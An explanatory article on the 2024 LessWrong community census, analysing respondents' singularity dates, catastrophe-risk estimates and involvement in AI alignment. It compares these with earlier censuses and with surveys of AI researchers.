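# The 2024 LessWrong Community Census: AI timelines, catastrophe risk and involvement in AI safety

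## What is the LessWrong census, and who answered it in 2024?

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), founded it in 2009. Many of its readers call themselves rationalists, meaning people who try to reason well and correct their own biases. Much of the forum's content is now about AI. In *No comment*, DirectedEvolution (2026) described the site as declining and "saturated with content about AI", and suspected that the AI boom had brought in people who come for AI rather than rationality.

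The LessWrong census is a volunteer survey of the forum's readers, held in most years since 2009. Most of its questions are about readers' age, work, politics, religion and use of the site, but a few are about AI. Respondents give the year in which they expect the singularity, the point at which technological progress, usually through AI smarter than humans, becomes too fast to foresee. They also estimate the chance of a global catastrophe before 2100 and say whether they belong to the community around AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

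### History of the census

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten (formerly Slate Star Codex) shares many readers with LessWrong, ran the first census in May 2009 and four more from 2011 to 2014. Other users then took it over, as the posts collected in LessWrong's *Surveys* show. The user Screwtape revived the census after a gap and has run every edition since.

| Edition | Run by | Responses |
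|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Scott Alexander | 166 |
| 2011 | Scott Alexander | 1,090 |
| 2012 | Scott Alexander | 1,195 |
| 2013 | Scott Alexander | 1,636 |
| 2014 | Scott Alexander | 1,503 |
| 2016 | Elo and namespace | 3,083 |
| 2017 | namespace | about 300 |
| 2020 | B Jacobs | 61 |
| 2022 | Screwtape | 186 |
| 2023 | Screwtape | 558 |
| 2024 | Screwtape | 279 |

Despite its name, the 2022 census collected answers in early 2023. Screwtape opened it on 30 January that year, only ten months before the 2023 census.

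Screwtape does not work for LessWrong and calls the census unofficial. Screwtape's main work is supporting meetups for readers of Astral Codex Ten, though Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, has sometimes paid Screwtape to help with large events. LessWrong's staff also suggest questions for the census. In *The LessWrong Community Census*, an introduction to the series, Screwtape values the census first for providing some real data to learn from and argue about, and second for what it shows about the userbase.

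### How Screwtape made the 2024 edition

Screwtape published a draft of the census on 1 November 2024 and asked readers to criticise it. According to the accompanying post, *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024), the draft began as a copy of the 2023 questions. Respondents had found the 2023 edition too long, so Screwtape cut the draft from about 150 questions to 95, in sixteen sections. The largest section had fifteen questions and asked for probabilities. Screwtape was reluctant to trim it because most of its questions had appeared in almost every edition.

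Screwtape most wanted the 2024 edition to test basic reasoning skills, such as whether people's stated probabilities are consistent with each other. The census had no section devoted to AI. The questions related to AI were mostly older ones that Screwtape kept for continuity, plus a few new ones about chatbot use that people requested in November.

The census opened on 2 December 2024 and collected answers for 33 days. Screwtape posted the results on 14 March 2025. The quick questions came first and people could submit the form at any point, so the number of answers varies from one question to the next. 274 people gave their age, 201 gave a year for the singularity and 66 gave an IQ score.

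Screwtape also included some questions to check whether people were answering seriously. One asked for the probability that a fair coin comes up heads, and 255 of 261 people typed 50, as instructed. Another asked for the probability that the Earth is flat. The highest answer was 4.2%, and only four people answered above 1%. Few respondents, then, were joking or clicking at random. These checks cannot show whether respondents resemble the readers who did not take the census.

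### Why the number of responses fell

The 2024 census received exactly half as many responses as the previous one, and 9% as many as the 2016 census, which received 3,083. Screwtape had hoped for more than a thousand, and blamed the low turnout on a busy December that left less time for promotion.

For the 2023 census, Screwtape arranged for the link to appear in different places at different times and tracked how many responses followed. Of the 544 people who said where they had found the link, 413 named LessWrong, 91 the chat platform Discord, and 16 a rationalist podcast, *The Bayesian Conspiracy*. Those 413 people alone outnumber all the 2024 respondents, so fewer people must have come through LessWrong in 2024, and less advertising elsewhere cannot explain the whole drop in responses.

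Screwtape also noted that Astral Codex Ten, the obvious place to advertise the census, has a competing annual survey that it emails to every subscriber. That survey drew 5,982 responses in 2024, down from 7,341 in 2022, a much smaller percentage decline than the census's.

### Who answered

The median respondent in 2024 was 31 years old. Of those who answered the relevant question, 49.3% lived in the United States, 91.6% were male at birth and 77.9% were white and non-Hispanic. About 70% had at least a bachelor's degree. More than half worked or studied in computing, including AI.

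The respondents were also unusually committed readers. About 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, the long series of essays by Yudkowsky on which the forum was built, and 27% had written a post that reached the front page. Screwtape did not believe that 27% of all LessWrong users had done so, and thought the figure reflected who fills in a survey. This is the usual weakness of a self-selected sample, because people who choose to take part may differ from those who do not.

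Screwtape also opened the census to people who only go to rationalist parties or read rationalist fiction, and 12.1% of respondents said they were not members of the LessWrong community. The form collected no email addresses. Screwtape had already conceded in *2022 Survey Results* that nothing proved the respondents were LessWrong users.

### How to read the results

Screwtape reports numerical answers in a compact format. The entry for age in 2024 is:

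32 + 10.1 (25, 31, 37) [n=274]

The first number is the mean. The second is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean; the plus sign does not mean the two should be added. The numbers in round brackets are the quartiles. A quarter of respondents were 25 or younger, half were 31 or younger, and three quarters were 37 or younger. The middle quartile, 31, is the median. The last number is how many people answered.

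The mean and median age are nearly equal, but a mean and median can differ widely when a few answers are extreme. Screwtape asked respondents to guess the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo, and the mean guess was about 103 million because one person had entered 25 billion. Without that answer the mean fell to 729, while the median stayed at 200. Even 729 is too high to describe a typical guess, since 33 people had guessed 1,000 or more. A standard deviation larger than the mean is a good warning of this problem, and the answers about the singularity have one too.

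The median describes what respondents thought, which may be far from the truth. For example, the correct number of stations was 882, and nobody's answer was within 10% of it.

### Comparing one year with another

A change in the results between two censuses can mean that people changed their minds. It can also mean that different people answered. The mix of respondents did change over Screwtape's three editions, though not in every respect:

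| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had taken an earlier census | 24.7% | 30.7% | 51.7% |
| Median age | 28 | 29 | 31 |
| Students | 20.3% | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Had never registered an account | 12.6% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 39.7% | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| Median years in the community | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lived in the United States | 51.1% | 49.6% | 49.3% |

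The first row changed most. The number of people who had taken an earlier census fell from 166 in 2023 to 140 in 2024, while the number of first-timers fell from 349 to 119, so first-timers accounted for nearly all of the fall in responses. Part of the rise in the percentage who had taken an earlier census was to be expected, since each edition adds to the number of people who have taken one before. The 2023 census was widely advertised, which probably explains why it had the most students and the most readers without an account.

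Suppose, for example, that 60% of repeat respondents and 30% of everyone else agree with some statement, and that nobody changes their mind between 2023 and 2024. Agreement would still rise from about 39% to about 46%, because repeat respondents made up a larger share of respondents in 2024. Chance adds further uncertainty, since even a properly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six points either way for a result near 50%.

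The census form includes an ID key, which Screwtape inherited from earlier organisers and kept because it sometimes makes it possible to compare the same person's answers across years. Screwtape wanted to know whether people reason better after long exposure to LessWrong, but the same method could show whether individuals had revised their forecasts about AI. It would cover only people committed enough to answer more than once. The comparisons over time that Screwtape published with the 2024 results are between whole groups of respondents, not individuals.

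The public dataset of 2024 answers leaves out respondents who let Screwtape count their answers in the totals but declined to have them published individually. Screwtape warned that other people's calculations might differ from the published results for this reason, or because of a mistake in the original analysis.

Screwtape ran another census the following winter, without the 2024 questions about chatbots, and planned to keep it open until at least 7 January 2026. It has since closed, and according to the closing note, the analysis was planned for late January 2026. If the timetable of recent years holds, a 2026 edition would open in early December.

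## When did respondents expect the singularity, and had the date moved since 2022?

The median respondent to the 2024 census expected the singularity in 2040, the same year as in the 2023 census and two and a half years earlier than in the 2022 census. A quarter of those who gave a year expected it by 2032, and a quarter expected it in 2060 or later.

### What Screwtape asked

The question was "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" Screwtape told respondents to assume that a singularity will happen, and to name the year that it was equally likely to happen before or after.

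The assumption changes the answer for anyone who thinks a singularity may never come. Suppose a person sees a 60% chance that one ever happens, including a 30% chance that it happens by 2040. Assuming one does happen, there is a 50% chance that it comes by 2040, so 2040 is the answer Screwtape wanted. Without the assumption, the answer would be the year by which the total chance reached 50%, which might be 2100. Commenters on an early edition had complained that its wording allowed both readings. One pointed out that a person who put the chance of any singularity barely above 50% could give an absurdly distant year.

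The published results count only numerical answers, so they leave out people who think a singularity too unlikely to be worth dating. In the draft, Screwtape asked these people to leave the question blank. A reader objected that a blank could also come from someone who forgot the question or found it boring. Screwtape agreed to have them type something like "N/A" instead, and a respondent's comment suggests that the final form allowed this. Of the 279 respondents, 201 gave a year. The other 78 include people who expect no singularity, people who skipped the question and people who had already submitted the form, and the results do not separate them.

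The next question in the results, on cryonics, got 262 answers, so about 61 people reached this part of the form without giving a year for the singularity. If all 61 expected no singularity, and we count them as later than every date given, the median for the whole group would fall between 2040 and 2060. That is the extreme case, since some of them must have just skipped the question.

The omission probably does not explain changes between editions, because the number of people who gave a year stayed at about three-quarters of the number who answered the cryonics question (78% in 2022, 75% in 2023 and 77% in 2024).

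### The answers from 2022 to 2024

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 2035 | 2033 | 2032 |
| Median | 2042.5 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Third quartile | 2060 | 2060 | 2060 |
| Years from the census to the median | 20.5 | 17 | 16 |
| Years between the outer quartiles | 25 | 27 | 28 |
| Mean of all answers | 9476 | 2051 | 2677 |
| Mean after removing outliers | 2059 | 2059 | 2062 |
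| People who gave a year | 135 | 397 | 201 |

The means of all answers are useless as forecasts. When Screwtape removed the eight respondents in 2024 who had given a year in the past or after 3000, the mean fell from 2677 to 2062 and the standard deviation from about 7,055 years to 68, but the quartiles did not change. The two means imply that the eight deleted answers averaged roughly the year 17,500.

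Screwtape called the choice of cut-off arbitrary, and it differed between editions. For *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape removed three answers, including the year 1,000,000. In 2023, Screwtape removed six answers that gave years in the past, which raised the mean from 2051 to 2071, and then removed all answers of 2500 or later, which lowered it to 2059. In 2024, Screwtape noticed a cluster of answers at 2500 but kept them. The adjusted means in the table look steady partly because Screwtape chose different cut-offs.

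Removing past dates can also remove sincere answers. Some 2024 census respondents answered that the singularity had happened the year before. They may have been joking, but respondents had to decide for themselves what "singularity" meant.

The median is a better guide, and it moved very little. It fell from 2042.5 in the 2022 edition to 2040 in the 2023 edition, then stayed there. The drop may be due to chance. If the 135 people who gave a year in 2022 had been a random sample, and their answers were spread evenly between the quartiles, the true median could have been anywhere from about 2040 to 2048. The mix of respondents also changed, which could have shifted the median.

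The change looks larger when measured in years remaining, because the median wait fell from 20.5 years to 16. The 2022 figure is about a year too high, because people answered that census in early 2023. Between then and December 2024, the median wait shortened by about four and a half years. Nearly two of those years are due to the passage of time, so respondents as a group moved the expected date only two or three years earlier.

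The date moved most clearly among the respondents who expected the singularity soonest. The first quartile became earlier in each edition after 2022, going from 2035 to 2033 and then to 2032. The third quartile stayed at 2060 throughout. People tend to answer with round numbers, which probably helps keep the median at 2040 and the third quartile at 2060 when opinions shift slightly.

### The much later dates before 2016

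Earlier respondents expected a far longer wait, and for a time the date was receding:

| | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Years to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | not given | 2067 | not given | 58 |
| 2011 | 2050 | 2080 | 2150 | 69 |
| 2014 | 2060 | 2090 | 2150 | 76 |
| 2024 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 | 16 |

The median respondent in 2014 was 26 and would have been 102 at the expected singularity. The median respondent in 2024 was 31 and would be 47. Screwtape described the change as a shift from something one's grandchildren would have to deal with to something that might happen in one's lifetime.

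Another question in the 2011 census mentioned the year 2100, and readers suspected that this had pulled people's guesses towards that date. Scott Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 people had responded, and found no significant difference between the answers before and after. Outliers were a problem in 2014 too, and Alexander noted in *2014 Survey Results* that the mean depended almost entirely on which answers one deleted, while the median hardly ever changed.

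The large shift toward earlier dates came between 2016 and 2022. The median in 2022 was earlier than the first quartile in 2016, and the third quartile in 2022 was earlier than the median in 2016. Screwtape was surprised and suspected a mistake in the analysis, but checked several of the older results posts and found the same figures. The question's wording had hardly changed, and the only difference Screwtape noticed was in the instructions about when to leave it blank.

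Screwtape attributed this to progress in AI. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. By the end of 2022 the public was using ChatGPT, and the 2022 census opened two months after its release. Screwtape argued that someone looking back in 2016 over the previous five years would have seen much less money going into AI and fewer rapid public advances.

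This is plausible, and the shift is too large for chance. A change in who took part could explain some of it, since the 2022 census was much smaller than the 2016 one. But fewer than a quarter of the people who gave a year in 2016 chose 2042 or earlier, compared with about half in 2022. A change in who took part could explain all of that only if people with early dates were far more likely to keep responding. Screwtape's chart has no data between 2016 and 2022, so the censuses cannot show which advance changed people's minds.

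### Should the answers have converged?

Screwtape was bothered that the quartiles had not moved closer together since 2022. Screwtape wrote that forecasts should ideally converge as the predicted date approaches, but the first quartile was getting earlier while the third held steady. Screwtape concluded that "we're less certain". The gap between the first and third quartiles did grow, from 25 years to 27 and then 28.

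The gap between the quartiles measures how much respondents disagreed with each other, not how uncertain each of them was, because each person gave a single year with no range around it. If every respondent in 2023 had believed there was a steady 4% chance of a singularity each year, each would have had a median 17 years away and answered 2040. The gap would have been zero, yet each person would have thought there was a one in four chance of a singularity within about 7 years and a one in four chance of waiting more than 34. A group of people who were each certain of a different date could also produce a wide gap with no individual uncertainty.

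In the same example, an individual's forecast need not narrow with time. If a year passes without a singularity and the person learns nothing new, the chance is still 4% a year and the median is still 17 years away, so it moves from 2040 to 2041. The range around it is as wide as before. Forecasts narrow when people learn something about the timing, as they do when a building nears completion. By this standard, a group whose median stayed at 2040 for a year had become slightly more confident of an early singularity.

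People's dates will converge only if they interpret the evidence in the same way, which is hard when they may mean different things by "singularity". One person may mean AI that improves itself within weeks, and another a complete transformation of the economy. They could agree about every coming advance in AI and still give dates decades apart.

Over a longer period, the answers converged. The gap between the first and third quartiles was 100 years in 2011 and 90 in 2014, and by 2024 it had shrunk by more than two thirds. The widening that bothered Screwtape was three years across three small samples, and could easily be chance. If it is real, it came entirely from the earliest dates moving further from the rest.

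### When AI would do experts' work

The 2023 census had a second question about timing, which avoided the word "singularity". While Screwtape was preparing that edition, a reader suggested asking when AI would be able to do all the tasks that expert knowledge workers currently do. Screwtape adopted the idea without the word "all", asking when AI would "be able to do intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do".

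The median of the 425 answers was 2030, and the first and third quartiles were 2026 and 2035. Thirty-one people gave 2023 or an earlier year. Screwtape conceded that the question's wording gave some support to those who thought GPT models had already met the description. AI could already do *some* of experts' intellectual tasks in 2023. Excluding those 31 people moved the first quartile to 2027 and left the median and third quartile unchanged.

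These dates are much earlier than the same census's dates for the singularity:

| 2023 census | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does experts' intellectual tasks | 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Singularity | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 |
| Difference in years | 7 | 10 | 25 |

People who expect AI that matches human experts to take over AI research and improve itself very quickly should give nearly the same year for expert-level AI and the singularity. The ten-year difference between the medians suggests that many respondents expected a substantial delay, or thought of a singularity as something well beyond expert-level AI. It could also mean that they read the question about experts loosely, as covering only some tasks.

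Calculating the delay that a typical person expected would require subtracting each person's date for AI matching experts from their date for the singularity, not comparing the two medians. The two groups also differed slightly, since 425 people answered the question about experts and 397 gave a year for the singularity. People who expect no singularity could still say when AI would match experts.

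A quarter of respondents expected AI to reach this level by the end of 2026. AI systems have now proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Those respondents were right on a loose reading of the question, but 2026 looks a little early if AI has to do everything that experts do.

The 2024 results contain no matching question, so they cannot show whether respondents had revised their expected date for expert-level work. That is unfortunate, because expert-level work is easier to recognise than a singularity and was expected soon enough to check.

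### How accurate were respondents' shorter forecasts?

Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2040, but the 2023 census also included questions about events due within about a year. In one, Screwtape asked for the probability that the general public would be able to use GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, paid or free, before the end of 2024. The median answer from 471 people was 60%, and the first and third quartiles were 40% and 75%.

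OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in time. Looking back on 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says there was no GPT-5 a year earlier. Most respondents had leaned slightly the wrong way, but a 60% forecast should fail four times in ten. The forecast also depended on one company's schedule and product name, which may have little to do with how fast AI was improving. Screwtape drafted a new version of the question for the 2024 census, with a deadline at the end of 2025, and a reader asked what would happen if OpenAI gave its next model a different name. The new version does not appear in the published results.

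In 2023, Screwtape also asked how likely it was that, by May 2024, a language model at least as capable as GPT-4 would hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, no more often than human experts do. The median answer was 20%. Screwtape observed that respondents were more optimistic than traders on Manifold, a prediction market.

Along with the 2024 results, Screwtape published Brier scores for people's 2023 predictions. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a person stated and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On the GPT-5 question alone, a person who said 60% scored 0.36, and one who said 40% scored 0.16.

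The check used six questions, including the two AI questions above. The other four asked whether the Dow Jones share index would rise, whether Hamas would still rule Gaza, whether the respondent's IQ was above that of most other respondents, and whether the respondent had guessed the weight of the Mars rover Opportunity to within 10%. Screwtape scored only the 80 people who had answered all six, about 14% of that year's respondents. The number was low because relatively few people had given an IQ score.

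The mean score was 0.213 and the median 0.201, with scores ranging from 0.088 to 0.443. The average respondent therefore did slightly better than someone who says 50% every time. The 39 people who had been in the community for more than five years averaged 0.202, and the 35 who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212. Screwtape doubted that these differences were meaningful.

It is hard to say whether an average Brier score of 0.213 is good. As a commenter pointed out, there is no normal Brier score, because scores depend on how difficult the questions are. Everyone also forecast the same six outcomes, so a single surprise would have worsened most people's scores. Only two of the six questions were about AI, so the average is very weak evidence of how well respondents forecast AI, even one year ahead.

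## How likely did respondents think a global catastrophe was, and how much of that was about AI?

The median respondent to the 2024 census put the chance of a global catastrophe (an event that kills more than 90% of humanity) before 2100 at 30%. The mean was 38.7%. Of the 236 people who answered, a quarter put the chance at 10% or less and a quarter put it at about 65% or more.

These answers cannot show how much of the risk respondents attributed to AI, because Screwtape asked about all kinds of catastrophe together. Screwtape also reversed the question after 2023, which is the only reason worry appears to have fallen steeply since then.

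### How the question changed direction

The 2022 and 2023 results label the question "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", but under that heading Screwtape asked for the chance that humanity "will make it to 2100 without any catastrophe" of this size. A respondent who saw a 20% risk was therefore supposed to enter 80.

Two commenters on the 2023 census pointed out that the question's heading and text were opposites, and one warned that people who skimmed might answer the wrong way round. Screwtape called the mismatch unfortunate, particularly because this was one of the questions Screwtape most wanted to repeat unchanged every year.

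Screwtape reversed the question for 2024, and the results label the new version "fixed". While the census was open, a commenter quoted it as asking for the chance that humanity "will NOT make it to 2100 without any catastrophe" of this size, and suggested removing the two negations, for example by asking for the chance that a catastrophe will wipe out 90% or more of humanity before 2100. The published results show only the label, so it is unclear whether Screwtape changed the wording before the census closed. With either wording, a higher number now means a higher risk.

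The 2022 and 2023 answers give the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so we have to subtract them from 100 to compare the three editions. This also swaps the first and third quartiles, because the people who were least confident of avoiding a catastrophe saw the most risk.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean as published | 59.2% | 57.6% | 38.7% |
| Mean risk of catastrophe | 40.8% | 42.4% | 38.7% |
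| First quartile of risk | 11.75% | 20% | 10% |
| Median risk | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Third quartile of risk | 70% | 70% | 65.25% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 31.7 | 32.9 | 31.1 |
| People who answered | 161 | 493 | 236 |

The mean perceived risk fell by 3.7 points in a year, though reading the first row as a single series would give a fall of 19 points. The 2022 figures in *2022 Survey Results* are just as easy to misread, because a published median of 70% means a median risk of 30%.

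### Did respondents become less worried after 2023?

A fall of 3.7 points could easily be chance. The standard error of a difference between two means depends on how widely the answers spread and how many people gave them. Here it is:

√(32.9²/493 + 31.1²/236) ≈ 2.5 points

The fall is therefore about one and a half standard errors. If opinion had not changed, random sampling would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The difference between 2022 and 2024 is even weaker evidence of a change, at 2.1 points with a standard error of 3.2.

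This calculation treats the respondents as two separate random samples, which they were not. Some people answered in both years, probably giving similar answers, which would make the true standard error a little smaller. But the mix of respondents also changed, and no standard error accounts for that.

Misreading may also explain part of the fall. Suppose the true mean risk is *m* and a fraction *f* of people answer the opposite question. After conversion, the reported mean is:

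(1 − *f*) × *m* + *f* × (100 − *m*)

If the true mean in 2023 was 38.7%, the same as in 2024, and 10% of respondents followed the heading instead of the text, the reported mean would have been about 41%. The mistake would then explain more than half of the apparent fall. If about one in six respondents made it, it would explain the entire fall.

Misreading the question raises the mean because most people's answers are below 50%. In 2023, a respondent who thought the risk was 5% and typed 5 would have been counted as thinking it was 95%. People could have misread the 2024 question too, since its double negative is hard to follow. If 10% of respondents answered it backwards, the true mean that year was about 36%.

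Nobody knows how many people misread either version. In 2023 Screwtape also asked for the probability that the statements in the catastrophe question and a question about global warming were both true. This cannot be more likely than either statement alone, but Screwtape noticed that individual respondents quite often gave it a higher probability. Reading one of the questions backwards would produce this inconsistency, but so would an ordinary mistake about probability.

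In 2024 Screwtape divided respondents by whether they were born on an odd or even day and gave the two groups different questions about American politics. Giving one group the old catastrophe question and the other the new one would have shown how much the change in wording mattered. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, does something similar in its surveys of AI researchers. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group kept assigning several versions at random because answers in early editions had depended on apparently unimportant choices of framing.

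Screwtape pointed out that estimates of the risk should fall slightly each year even if opinions don't change, because less time remains before 2100 for anything to go wrong. A 38.7% risk spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.65% a year, and one safe year lowers the total by only 0.4 percentage points. The census would need tens of thousands of respondents to detect that. The decline also may not be steady, because people who think most of the danger will come when AI first surpasses humans should hardly lower their estimates until that has happened safely.

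### Why the answer is not a probability of AI doom

People who worry about AI often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The census's catastrophe answers differ from a p(doom) in two ways, one of which tends to make them higher and the other lower.

The census question is broader because it covers any cause that kills enough people, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an asteroid. It also covers disasters that fall short of extinction, since 5% of humanity might survive and rebuild.

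But it is narrower because it excludes futures in which most people survive and permanently lose control to AI. Someone who thought that outcome very likely and mass death unlikely would correctly give a low answer.

Someone who sees a 30% chance of any catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity cannot consistently see more than a 30% chance of AI causing one by the same date. So if respondents read the question correctly and were consistent, at least half of those who answered in 2024 thought the chance of such an AI catastrophe was 30% or less. The answers set no lower limit, because a respondent who answered 30% might have attributed all of that risk to AI or none of it.

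Two other forecasts attribute roughly 60% of the total risk to AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate was about one in six (16.7%), with about 10 percentage points from AI.

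If LessWrong respondents had divided their 38.7% in the same way, about 23 points would have come from AI. AI's share may well have been higher, though. If respondents agreed with Metaculus users that everything other than AI adds only 2 points, AI would account for almost 37 of the 38.7 points. That is probably too high, because it is easier to imagine something other than AI killing 90% of humanity than killing nearly everyone. The census had no question about causes, so its results cannot narrow the range of 23 to 37 points or rule out a lower figure.

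### What people who work on these risks thought

The Summit on Existential Security is a meeting for leaders in AI safety and work on extinction risks. In February 2026 its organisers asked people due to attend how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

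The organisers did not name AI as the cause either. One respondent said most of their estimate came from the indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. That respondent could be very worried about AI and still give the census a low number.

The attendees' mean was almost five points lower than the LessWrong respondents', even though the attendees' question included disempowerment. With only 59 people in one group, the gap could easily be chance. The different definitions could also explain it, because a disaster that killed 95% of humanity would count in the census but would not be extinction. The attendees were also not a neutral panel, and one commenter objected that the organisers had chosen people partly because they shared a particular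 set of views.

The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and differences in expected timing accounted for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

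Anyone could run the same check on the public 2024 census data. If people who expected an early singularity also gave higher chances of catastrophe, that would suggest AI was behind much of their worry. It would not prove this, since a pessimistic person might rate every risk as high, and someone might fear an AI catastrophe without expecting it soon.

### What AI researchers thought when asked about AI

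In the 2023 edition of its survey, AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One version of its question about AI risk was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

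| | Outcome | Must AI be the cause? | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong respondents, 2024 | More than 90% of humanity killed | No | 2100 | 30% | 38.7% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No | 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Yes | None | 5% | 16.2% |

The researchers' median is a sixth of the LessWrong respondents'. The lack of a deadline in the researchers' question cannot explain their lower median, because an event is at least as likely to happen eventually as by 2100. Restricting the question to AI could explain the gap only if the typical LessWrong respondent attributed about five sixths of the risk to other causes, which would be surprising on a forum so preoccupied with AI. LessWrong respondents were probably more worried about AI than the researchers were,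 but the census doesn't show by how much.

The researchers' answers are also better evidence about the group they came from. AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 authors, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid people to take part. About 15% responded, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which suggests that people with a special interest in AI risk weren't pulling the overall median up. The survey's other versions of the extinction question, one of which set a limit of a hundred years, had medians of 5% or 10%.

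The 2023 answers are old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. In July 2025, Grace said the results should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), a forum post asking for newer data. Other researchers were still using the 2023 edition for comparison in March 2026.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. The altered wording and more than two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference. The audience was also self-selected, like the census's respondents, and people who choose to come to an event about the dangers of AI may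 give higher estimates.

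## How many respondents were involved in AI safety?

In 2024, 23.8% of respondents called themselves members of the AI alignment community. This is the closest available measure, because the published results include no question about whether respondents worked in AI safety, meaning work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. On a separate question, 15.4% gave AI as their field of work or study, but that figure includes people who build AI products. The share who worked on AI safety for a living was probably well under a quarter, since people can feel part of the community without doing the work.

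The census had room for a direct question about involvement in AI safety. *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* set aside up to five places for questions from neighbouring communities and invited their organisers to suggest some. The five in the published results are linked to the Guild of the Rose (a group that runs rationality workshops), Vibecamp (a festival) and *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, and none is about AI safety. The request for suggestions for the 2025 edition listed AI alignment among nine groups that Screwtape hoped would supply a question, but it did not propose one about AI safety jobs.

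### Members of the AI alignment community

Screwtape listed eleven communities in 2024 and asked respondents whether they considered themselves members of each. They could answer "yes", "sorta" or "no". These five had the most members:

| Community | Yes | Sorta | No | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 45.5% | 42.4% | 12.1% | 264 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 33.1% | 38.0% | 28.9% | 263 |
| Effective altruism | 26.0% | 30.6% | 43.4% | 265 |
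| AI alignment | 23.8% | 28.8% | 47.3% | 260 |
| *The Bayesian Conspiracy* | 13.6% | 13.2% | 73.3% | 258 |

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways to help others, and many of its members see AI as a serious danger.

The 23.8% for AI alignment represents 62 people. If the respondents had been a random sample of readers, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.238 × 0.762 / 260) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

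The true share would then probably lie between 19% and 29%. Self-selection adds uncertainty and could make the survey's figure too high or too low. Alignment researchers may be unusually committed to LessWrong and keen to take part, or they may read only the technical posts and ignore a community survey.

Adding the people who said "sorta" brings the total to 52.7%. It is hard to know what they meant, because a "sorta" could come from someone who reads alignment posts but does no research, or from someone who works on AI policy and thinks of alignment as the technical side. Respondents also seem to have been cautious about claiming membership of anything. Fewer than half gave an unqualified yes even for LessWrong, whose census they were filling in, so some people who were active in alignment may have answered "sorta".

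Many members did not work mainly in AI. Only 41 respondents gave AI as their field, so at least 21 of the 62 members named another field or skipped that question. Some of them may still have worked on alignment, for example as mathematicians or philosophers.

These figures have no earlier equivalents. The 2023 results cover seven communities, and AI alignment is not among them. Respondents could write in others, and "AI Safety" came up often. This surprised Screwtape, who did not think of AI safety as a community but accepted that such a small field probably was one. Five people that year named AI safety as the most important community in their lives, compared with 33 who named the rationality community, 16 who named effective altruism and 40 who named their family.

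A year earlier, AI safety did not appear among the write-in answers reported in *2022 Survey Results*. The difference may reflect the growth of the field, but the 2023 census also had three times as many respondents. Write-in answers are a poor measure of a community's size because people must think of the community and type its name. The 2024 figure comes from a listed option, so comparing it with the earlier write-in answers cannot show whether membership had grown.

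### People who worked or studied in AI

Screwtape asked respondents for the field in which they currently worked or studied, and told people with more than one to choose the most important. One of the options was "Computers (AI)":

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "Computers (AI)" | 32 | 82 | 41 |
| People who answered | 178 | 526 | 267 |
| Share | 18.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |

The share fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points. Even if nothing had changed, random samples of this size would differ by at least 2.6 points nearly half the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the share had fallen by about seven points or more.

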